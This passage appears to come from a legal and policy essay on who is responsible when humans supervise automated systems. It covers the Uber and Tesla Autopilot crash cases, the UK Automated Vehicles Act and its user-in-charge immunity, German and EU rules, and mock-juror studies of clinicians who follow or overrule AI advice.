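Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it deleted the record of where she had been. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, usually as ones standing still or travelling along the next lane. The software also made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people cross this way, because its operator training, which used motorised dummies as pedestrians on a closed course, covered jaywalkers.

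Uber added the one-second delay in braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely, not if it could only make the impact less severe.

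Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was on, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car's emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but in a separate track test in Britain, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal.

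Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on the system's behaviour. It then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter. This let the company run more cars, but it also removed a colleague who might have noticed a hazard or objected to the operator using a phone.

### Should the operator come first?

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It said Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and not guarding adequately against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing causes it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

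There is a good case for this order. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, enough to prevent the crash. Vasquez was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. Uber banned operators from using phones, and she had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who had misleading instruments, she mainly had to keep watching the road.

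But the estimate of two to four seconds assumes sustained attention, and the same investigators wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement. Even an attentive operator who saw Herzberg would therefore have had to guess whether the car had detected her and was about to slow down. Waiting one second to find out would have used a quarter to a half of the available time.

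Uber could also have foreseen the distraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Nine dismissals for the same offence in less than a year meant there was a problem with the job as well as with the people doing it. Uber caught those 18 even though its managers seldom checked the camera recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever looked at Vasquez's recordings.

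The changes Uber made afterwards support this view. It put a second person back in the car, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. None of these changes required finding operators who concentrate better. The NTSB also addressed all six of its recommendations to Uber, government bodies and an association of vehicle administrators.

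Naming Vasquez first is therefore defensible as an account of what could most easily have prevented the crash that night, but it is much less useful for preventing the next one. The order also matters outside the safety board, which says that it does not assign blame. Billeaud's (2023) news report on the sentencing, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, changed "probable cause" to "main cause".

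### A clear role and a guilty plea

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Uber as a corporation. The outcome is almost the reverse of the 2026 French ruling on Air France 447, which held only the companies criminally liable.

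The lawyers disagreed about what Vasquez was looking at. According to Billeaud, her lawyers said that she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to choose between these accounts. If her lawyers' account was true, Uber had a second role problem, because an operator who must watch the road should not also have to read work messages.

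Uber had told the defendant to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only." She also had to record unusual events on the tablet, but the prosecutor was right that her main duty was clear.

The clarity of the operator's role probably made her easier to prosecute. A lawyer can describe her failure to watch the road in one sentence, but explaining Uber's failings involves radar frequencies, staffing and the treatment of reclassified objects. Porter and colleagues require a good role to be achievable as well as clear, and hers was hard to sustain for a whole shift.

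A vaguer role might not have helped Vasquez either, because Arizona law already required drivers to take care and not to watch television, and a jury could have relied on that. A clear rule can also protect an operator who follows it. If the cameras had shown her watching the road and reacting half a second too late, her lawyers could have used Uber's instructions in her defence. Operators get this protection only if they are able to follow the rule, so employers have another reason to check that it is realistic.

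### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla drivers who use Autopilot, a Level 2 system, have the same duty to watch the road, but they are unpaid and don't get three weeks of training. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, a couple standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

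The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's pre-trial ruling, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), shows that McGee understood his role. He testified that he knew before the crash that he had to react to stop signs, and that the car would not. But he also testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. That belief was wrong, and it may have led him to underestimate the danger of looking down.

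Tesla, like Uber, had records of inattention. In the three months McGee owned the car, it logged 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the last trip, he already had one strikeout and was one warning short of another. Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of the system. According to the manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

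In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It put the compensatory damages, which pay for the harm itself, at about $129 million. Tesla has to pay only its own share of these:

$129 million × 0.33 ≈ $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing its total to about $243 million. McGee's share was about $86 million, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

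Tesla therefore owes most of the money, although the jury found the driver mostly at fault. The percentages divide responsibility for the crash, while punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct. The split is a jury's judgement rather than a measurement like Douer and Meyer's score, and it puts much less blame on the driver than the ratings in Avery's "fumble bias" experiments do.

### The argument about the accelerator

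Before the crash in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver, McGee, was pressing the accelerator to go faster than the 45 mph that Autopilot's cruise control allowed on the road. Tesla argued that this overrode Autopilot, which therefore had nothing to do with the crash. About a minute before the impact, the car had displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake.

This is a serious argument, because a driver who chooses the speed controls an important part of the driving. But both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when the driver presses the pedal by up to 20 per cent, and that McGee had not pressed it further. The car also continued to steer. They disputed whether the pedal had switched off the speed control and the emergency braking. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, by contrast, describes a Texas crash in which the driver had pressed the pedal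 all the way down.

The plaintiffs had difficulty showing that Autopilot caused the crash. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for the phone even in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. Judge Beth Bloom still let the main claims go to trial. She reasoned that McGee's unsafe driving did not by itself make him solely responsible, especially since he had testified that he was counting on Autopilot to prevent a crash (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

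Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, and she refused in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. The court had not published a decision by early December 2026, so the verdict stands but is not final.

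Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash. The plaintiffs had said that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers with a camera, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The groups reply that these features were not standard at the time, that braking for off-road objects could cause rear-end collisions, and that punishing a company for omitting these features will discourage it from offering safety technology at all.

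The argument about braking is good, but it is weaker for blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Tesla's manual already told drivers not to use the steering function on those roads, so it would be odd for the company to consider enforcing that restriction too unusual.

The punitive damages may be easier to attack than the finding of fault. In its motion to the trial judge, Tesla (2025) argued that Florida law caps them at three times the company's share of the compensatory damages, which is about $128 million. If the court multiplied the whole compensatory award instead, the cap would be about $387 million, well above the punitive damages the jury awarded.

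The verdict made Tesla share the responsibility but left most of it with the driver. Even if the verdict survives, it will do little for drivers who are themselves injured. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that in most states, a driver whom a jury found 67 per cent at fault would recover nothing from Tesla. The plaintiffs in this case were bystanders, whom nobody could accuse of misusing the car, but in most fatal Autopilot crashes the person killed is the driver.

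### Remote assistants for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has no operator in the car. Passengers have no duty to watch the road, and some fall asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger in Los Angeles who dozed off on the way home from a party and woke to find firefighters opening the door. Soon passengers may have no way to take over. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that US regulators are clearing the way for taxis without steering wheels.

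The people who assist these cars sit at screens elsewhere. SAE distinguishes *remote driving*, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance, from *remote assistance*, in which a person gives the car information or advice when it meets something it cannot handle. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes its remote staff as assistants. The car might send a question about which lane is open, and a person looks at the camera images and answers. The software keeps driving and determines how to use the answer.

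An assistant's authority is therefore much narrower than Vasquez's was. Nobody expects an assistant to spot a pedestrian and brake within two seconds. The car can usually stop and wait, so the assistant has more time and doesn't have to watch an uneventful road. The job avoids much of what Bainbridge thought was wrong with monitoring work.

An assistant can still give a harmful answer. Suppose a taxi stops behind a bus and prompts an assistant to check whether the bus's red warning lights are flashing. The image is blurred, and the assistant answers no. The taxi drives past and hits a child. The company's log would contain the question, the answer and the assistant's name, much like the signed approval at the waterworks. It would be less likely to contain the decision to use a cheap camera or to give each assistant so many cars.

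In the United States, who would be responsible for this depends largely on state law. Under vicarious liability, a company would normally have to pay for an employee's careless answer, though it might dispute this if the assistant worked for a contractor. States can also impose duties on the company directly. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. The state can revoke a company's licence whichever employee made the mistake. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act goes further by requiring a company to accept responsibility before the car is on the road.

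None of these American rules would necessarily stop a prosecutor from charging an assistant, just as Uber's own duties did not stop one from charging Vasquez. The best protection may be to design the question so that the assistant can answer "I can't tell" instead of guessing, and the taxi then stays where it is until someone gets a better view.

Companies also have to decide how many cars one remote assistant can help. A power cut that darkens every traffic light in a district could make hundreds of taxis ask for help at once, and an assistant with a long queue will be tempted to answer quickly. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, argues that the rules should cover exceptional situations as well as ordinary ones. For remote assistance, a rule could set a maximum queue length and require the company to take cars off the road when requests exceed it. A manager who can see the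 whole fleet would be responsible for that decision, not the assistant answering one car.

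## Laws that name the responsible party in advance

Courts divided responsibility for the Uber and Tesla crashes years afterwards. Legislators can assign some of that responsibility before a car goes on the road, as Britain's Parliament tried to do in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Once the Act is fully in force, a car may drive itself only if the government has authorised it and a named company has accepted responsibility for how it drives. Prosecutors will not be able to charge the person in the driving seat for most of what the car does. The main provisions have not yet taken effect, so no court has tested them.

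### Three roles

To qualify for authorisation, a car must be able to travel "autonomously", safely and legally in specified places and conditions. Under section 1, a car travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot would both have failed this test because they needed someone to watch the road, and their drivers would have kept all of a driver's legal duties.

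The *authorised self-driving entity* is the company, or occasionally the individual, legally responsible for the way the car drives. It must make sure that the car continues to pass the test, and its name goes on a public register. Naming one responsible party is useful when several companies are involved, as with London's first self-driving taxis. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) describes Ford cars with technology from the British company Wayve, booked through Uber. After a crash, each company could blame another. For an authorised car, one company must hold the role at all times, regardless of its contracts with the others.

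Some self-driving features require a person to sit where they could control the car. While such a feature is on and that person is not controlling the car, they are the *user-in-charge*. When the feature is off, they are the driver. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that the user-in-charge must stay awake, in the driving seat and fit to drive, but does not have to watch the road. They may watch a film on the car's built-in screen, which turns off when they are needed, but may not use a mobile phone.

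Some cars will carry only passengers, or nobody at all. A *licensed no-user-in-charge operator* must oversee those journeys and is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems, such as a taxi stopping across a junction. One company may be both the operator and the self-driving entity. It will be a crime to use a car that nobody is able to control unless it has an authorised feature or a licensed operator. The maximum sentence will be two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone.

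The named company does not inherit a human driver's criminal liability. If an authorised car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, that is a "traffic infraction" under the Act, and the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or make amends, or suspend the car's authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it misleads the regulator about safety. But causing death by dangerous driving has no corporate equivalent, so a bereaved family might see the company fined for something that would have sent a human driver to prison. This is close to the retribution gap Danaher described. Prosecutors could still charge a company with corporate manslaughter, but only for a gross failure in how it managed its activities. In the Act's favour, suspending an authorisation can take every car of that type out of self-driving use, which is likely to protect more people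 than imprisoning one driver.

### The user's immunity and its limits

Section 47 protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for any offence that arises from "the way in which a vehicle is driven", including its use of lights and signals. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the user commits no offence.

The protection can continue after the user takes the wheel. Suppose the car pulls out in front of a motorcyclist, the user grabs the wheel, and the motorcyclist is hurt anyway. The user is still immune if the injury resulted from what the car did, unless their own driving afterwards also contributed and fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". Participants in Avery's experiments put most of the fault on drivers who had just received control, so this rule may protect people whom a jury would otherwise tend to blame. Courts will have to decide whether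 "the circumstances" include the user having been distracted, for example by a film, until seconds before taking over.

Section 48 contains four exceptions to the immunity:

- The car has issued a *transition demand*, a formal request that the user take over within a set time, and that time has run out.
- The user has voluntarily left the car parked or stopped somewhere illegal.
- The car has used a road without paying a required toll or charge.
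- The user has tampered with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to, or knows that someone else has.

The last three are fairly easy to justify because they concern things the user can control. The first is harder to justify, and it has an exception. The car must deal safely with a user who does not respond, and if it fails to, the user keeps immunity for whatever results from that failure.

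Under section 49, the user-in-charge otherwise counts as the driver. They need a licence, must not be over the alcohol limit, and must make sure children wear seat belts. It will also be an offence to turn on self-driving when the car is in an obviously dangerous state, such as when a tyre is badly damaged. Someone who climbs into the back while the car is moving keeps the driver's duties until another person takes over or the feature is turned off. Under the wording of section 46, they are no longer a user-in-charge, so they probably lose the immunity. Section 50 lets ministers change older traffic laws to clarify how they apply to users.

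Under section 51, a defendant who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition demand had run out. English criminal law requires them to show that this is more likely than not. But a user who argues that the car failed to deal safely with their lack of response need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The section also protects a user who relies on an authorisation that the government has withdrawn, if they could not reasonably have known about the withdrawal.

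### One journey

In an invented example, a commuter owns an authorised car in 2028. Its self-driving feature works on motorways and gives the user ten seconds to take over.

| Time | What happens | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00:00 | The commuter drives to the motorway | Commuter, as driver |
| 8:15:00 | The commuter turns on self-driving and starts a film | Self-driving entity |
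| 8:30:00 | The car does 60 mph in a 50 mph zone | Self-driving entity |
| 8:40:00 | The car reaches roadworks it cannot handle and issues a transition demand, and the film stops | Self-driving entity |
| 8:40:10 | The time runs out, and the car sounds a second alert | Commuter, unless the car fails to deal safely with the lack of response |
| 8:40:16 | The car comes to a stop in its lane | Commuter, with the same exception |
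| 8:40:25 | The commuter takes the wheel and drives on | Commuter, as driver |

If the commuter had taken the wheel at 8:40:06, they would have become the driver at that moment. A user who responds quickly therefore loses a few seconds of immunity that a slower user would keep. This creates a slightly odd incentive to respond slowly, although few people will be thinking about section 47 while the car is alerting them.

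The weakest point is between 8:40:10 and 8:40:25, when the commuter is responsible for a car that the software is still controlling. This is an authority-responsibility mismatch. The exception for unsafe stops protects the commuter only if the car breached its requirements. If the car stopped in a live lane as the regulator had approved, and a lorry then hit it, the commuter might have no immunity.

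It is unclear what offence the commuter would have committed. According to the Department for Transport, a user who does not take over becomes responsible for the car's driving and for the consequences of not resuming control. The text of section 49 seems narrower. It treats the user as a driver, but does not attribute to the user any behaviour of the car that the user did not bring about. On that reading, prosecutors would have to base a charge on the commuter's failure to act rather than on the stop itself. These sections also make no exception for a user who has fainted, who would have to rely on the general criminal law.

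Responsibility for obeying police instructions can pass to the user in a similar way. If an officer signals the car to pull over, the car may immediately issue a transition demand and relay the instruction to the user before the time to take over runs out. The instruction binds the user as soon as they take control or when that time ends. Until then, neither the car nor the user has to obey the officer.

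### What is in force

Nobody in Britain is yet a user-in-charge, because the role exists only in an authorised car. Ministers cannot authorise one until a statement of safety principles has taken effect, and both Houses of Parliament must first approve the statement. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the draft that the government published for consultation in June, proposes ten principles, including obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards and responding safely to the emergency services. The proposed standard is that of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than the average for human drivers because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The consultation was due to close on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

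The draft principles do not cover handing control back to a user, which the government has left to other rules. Those rules have not yet settled how much time the commuter would get to take over. The Act sets no minimum, and in December 2025 the Department for Transport asked whether there should be one and how long it should be. An existing United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires at least ten seconds, which many countries treat as a benchmark. The draft of a broader UN regulation, expected to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it, sets no minimum and leaves manufacturers to justify their own figure. TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched* reports that the government planned to consult on the drafted rules in the second half of 2026 and have them in place from the second half of 2027.

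One part of the Act is already in force. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers in pilot services, with or without a safety driver. Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September without one of these permits. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that their cars are licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles. A driver must therefore sit at the wheel, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible throughout the journey. These drivers have much the same role that Rafaela Vasquez had in Arizona, and the Act's immunity does not cover them.

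According to *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (Wright, 2026), none of the three companies or partnerships hoping to run driverless taxis in London had formally applied for a permit by mid-October. Control of these services is also disputed. The national government issues the permits, monitors performance and enforces the rules. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, must consent before a service starts, but its strategy director told London Assembly members that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommends transferring the permit power to the city. Londoners will probably complain to the mayor about a taxi that blocks a bus lane, so there is a fair case for giving the mayor's transport authority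 some power to deal with it.

### Germany, the European Union and the sea

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch off the self-driving function and approve manoeuvres remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle can only pass a parked lorry by crossing a solid white line, for example, it must propose the manoeuvre and send enough data for the supervisor to judge it. The supervisor should approve the manoeuvre only if the data allow a proper assessment and it would not endanger anyone. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre from the supervisor that would put people at risk, and must instead bring itself to a safe state.

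On paper, this matches authority to ability well. The vehicle's keeper, usually a company, must make sure that someone performs the supervisor's duties and must insure that person. Injured people can claim from the keeper without proving fault. But the supervisor has no immunity like the British user's and could be prosecuted for a careless approval. Britain does not protect remote staff either, because section 46 applies only to someone inside the car.

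For cars that still need a driver on standby, German law is stricter than the British Act. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must take over without delay when the car issues a takeover request or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer be used as intended. A British user who ignored smoke from the dashboard would keep the immunity for how the car drives until the time allowed by a transition demand ran out. The German rule might prevent some crashes, but it also makes drivers easier to prosecute, since many things look obvious after an accident.

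The European Union's AI Act covers a much wider range of systems, including software for hiring and for assessing credit, but largely leaves road vehicles to separate safety rules. Article 14 requires the *provider*, which develops a high-risk AI system or puts its own name on one, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

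Those words are close to the earlier principle that authority should not exceed ability. An employer who gives a clerk 400 decisions an hour to check, and no training, would have trouble claiming to comply. The AI Act also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine, although awareness alone is unlikely to eliminate automation complacency. The Act does not protect the clerk from dismissal or a lawsuit, or determine who must compensate a victim.

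These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. Under the code, every ship must still have a human master, however autonomous it is. The master may be ashore, in a remote operations centre, but must have the means to intervene when necessary. The code is voluntary for now, and the IMO plans to bring a mandatory version into force in 2032.

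Keeping one person in charge makes more sense for a ship than for a car, because a ship in open water often has many minutes to avoid a collision. It makes less sense in a crowded harbour, or when the satellite link between the master and the ship fails. If the link fails, the ship has to follow a fallback plan prepared in advance, such as holding its position. The master's responsibility for a poor plan ought to depend on whether the master had the authority to reject it before the ship sailed.

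### Passing the duty back to the user

A company that accepts responsibility on a public register may try to shift some of it back to users through its contract terms. Those terms could not remove a user's immunity, because a private contract cannot make someone guilty of an offence. Nor can a British business use its terms to exclude liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence. Contracts have more influence over who pays for damage. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, for example, an insurance policy can exclude an owner's own losses if the owner failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. A company that sends frequent updates and labels them all critical would therefore make its customers more likely to be at fault.

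A company can pass the duty back to the user more effectively through the car's design than through a contract. The company decides when the car issues a transition demand, and may be able to decide how long the user has to take over. A shorter period means the car does not have to plan as far ahead and responsibility moves to the user sooner. At 70 mph, a car travels about 313 metres in ten seconds and 125 metres in four. A person can put their hands on the wheel within four seconds, but may not have worked out which lane is closed or what the van behind is doing.

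The Act offers some protection against this. The regulator must aim to ensure that the period is long enough for the user to prepare and take control, that the car keeps driving safely until it ends, and that the car can cope if nobody responds. A car therefore could not lawfully drive towards a wall and hand over one second before impact. But these aims apply only "so far as" the minister considers "reasonably practicable", and the manufacturer will know much more than the regulator about how its customers respond.

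A fixed minimum of ten seconds would be easy to enforce, but it might be too long for a simple handover and too short for a complicated one. A better rule would combine a minimum with tests on ordinary users who are absorbed in a film and do not expect to be asked to take over. The slow responses matter most, as with the pilots of the 737 MAX. If one user in twenty needs eighteen seconds, a ten-second limit will regularly make people responsible for cars they are not yet ready to drive.

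Frequent demands would also be a problem, because a car that asked for help fifteen times on a half-hour commute might meet the requirements each time and still require its user to keep watching the road in practice. The regulator could discourage this by publishing how often each model issues demands and how many expire without a response, since high numbers would suggest that the car was not really driving itself.

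### Whether the company has the evidence and the money

The immunity depends on records that the user does not control. Suppose the commuter says that no alert sounded at 8:40:00, but the car's log shows a demand that began then and expired ten seconds later. The commuter has to prove that the demand had not validly expired, but the self-driving entity probably holds the log and has an interest in showing that its car worked. The log also might not record a faulty speaker.

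The government can require companies to collect and share data, including with insurers. Traffic Technology Today describes insurers' access to vehicle data as a central issue in the government's call for evidence. But an insurer's access would not necessarily help a defendant, because each sharing rule must state its purpose and sharing the data for an unauthorised purpose is a crime. The rules could solve this by giving users an automatic right to the records of any journey for which they face prosecution, including a test of whether the alert worked. Parliament could also reverse the burden of proof, requiring the prosecution to show that a valid demand had run out, because the prosecution is better placed to get the log and pay an expert to read it.

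The company may lack evidence too. A carmaker that buys its driving software from a supplier could become the self-driving entity and be responsible for code it cannot inspect. It can protect itself by insisting on access to the code before it signs the supply contract. This is a good reason to name the company in advance, because the supplier has much less reason to cooperate after a crash. The Act's incident inspectors will also be able to gather evidence, though not to assign blame.

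The self-driving entity's finances matter mainly over the long term. Injured people should not have to depend on them, because under the 2018 Act the car's insurer generally pays first and can then claim from whoever was at fault. But someone has to keep updating the software for the life of the car, which may be fifteen years or more. The Department for Transport wants the entity to have enough resources for updates, penalties and compensation orders, and suggests that it could prove this with an overdraft facility or insurance instead of cash reserves. That makes it easier for small companies to enter the market, but an overdraft is weak security for the later years, since a bank can withdraw it when a company gets into trouble.

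If the company collapsed and nobody took over its role, the government would have grounds to suspend the authorisation. The commuter could then no longer lawfully use the car's expensive self-driving feature, and would again be responsible for everything the car did on the road. A bond or an industry fund, paid for when each car is sold, could pay for updates until another company accepted the role.

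## Clinicians and employees who sign off AI decisions

British law will protect the user of a self-driving car from prosecution for most of what the car does. Radiologists who sign reports after an AI has examined the scans have no such immunity, nor do clerks who approve payments that an AI agent has prepared. Their signatures give patients and customers someone to hold accountable, but a signature improves the decision only if the person signing can recognise a bad AI proposal and is free to reject it.

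### Radiologists and mock jurors

In 2025 Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published a randomised experiment in *NEJM AI* on how jurors might judge a radiologist who works with AI. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one who missed a cancer. Each person read one of five versions. In one, the radiologist worked alone, and in the other four, an AI had also examined the scan and either missed the abnormality too or found it. Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. They all then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

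| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its alerts are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, the share of participants who sided against the radiologist rose by almost 17 percentage points when the radiologist overruled a correct AI. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong made no significant difference compared with having no AI.

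Jurors can reasonably be harsher when the AI found the bleed, because a radiologist who has just received an alert has more reason to look closely than one who hasn't. But how much harsher they are seems to depend on how reliable they assume the alert to be. When participants learned that half the alerts were false alarms, the penalty disappeared in the brain-bleed case, though it shrank only a little in the cancer case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein as saying that people tend to imagine AI "is magic and gets everything perfect".

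A trial also gives jurors an unrepresentative sample of the radiologist's decisions. Suppose an AI raises 100 alerts, half of them false. A radiologist rightly dismisses 48 of the false alarms, which spares those patients unnecessary tests, but wrongly dismisses two real bleeds. Only the two patients with bleeds have a reason to sue. The review *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. This may make the evidence against the radiologist easy to find.

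Radiologists seem much less impressed by these alerts than the mock jurors were. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* describes a survey of 65 radiologists who used an AI to detect brain bleeds. Only two agreed that they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. A third said the time spent on false alarms outweighed the system's benefits. If they are right about their system, they have to overrule it often, and each time they risk the harshest verdict in the table.

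Hospitals may be able to reduce that risk by having radiologists read each scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment by Bernstein's team, with 282 participants, in which the radiologist again missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan once, after the alert, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result.

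The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so the extra reading did not help this patient. Participants may have given credit for effort, or for forming an independent opinion first. The experiment cannot separate the two, and it did not measure whether double reading catches more bleeds. A hospital that adopted double reading only for legal protection would be using more of its radiologists' time for that purpose.

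### Following the AI or overruling it

Some legal scholars worried that the law would make doctors too reluctant to follow AI. Malpractice law tends to favour standard care, so a doctor who followed an AI's unusual but good advice would be taking a legal risk. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this concern on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and extended it to Germany, where courts usually appoint medical experts to advise on such cases.

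Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The American averages were:

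| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Participants rated doctors 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whether that dose was standard or unusual. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants judged accepting and rejecting its advice about equally reasonable.

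The 248 German physicians in the study also thought less of a doctor who rejected a standard recommendation (5.31) than of one who accepted it (6.03). This suggests that the pressure to follow the AI may not come only from jurors who know little about medicine.

Clinicians may therefore face blame for following an incorrect AI recommendation, since half the mock jurors still sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed. They face more blame for overruling a correct one. A doctor who thought only about lawsuits would accept the AI's recommendation whenever it matched standard care, and would be wary of dismissing its alerts. This legal incentive and automation complacency both encourage doctors to defer to the AI, so a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes has to counter both.

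The size of this incentive is uncertain. All four American averages were above the midpoint of the scale, so participants generally thought the doctor's decision was reasonable even though it had harmed the patient. The chemotherapy study also tested only one scenario, in which the hospital already used the AI routinely. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, nevertheless believes that radiologists have too much to lose by disagreeing with AI, according to Penn State, and that patients undergo unnecessary scans and anxiety as a result.

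### What medical boards expect of doctors

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm that follows.

Under this policy, doctors should be able to give a reason whether they follow the AI or depart from it. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from its advice should also document why and be ready to defend the decision if the patient is harmed. In principle, this is fairer than the mock jurors were, because both choices require justification.

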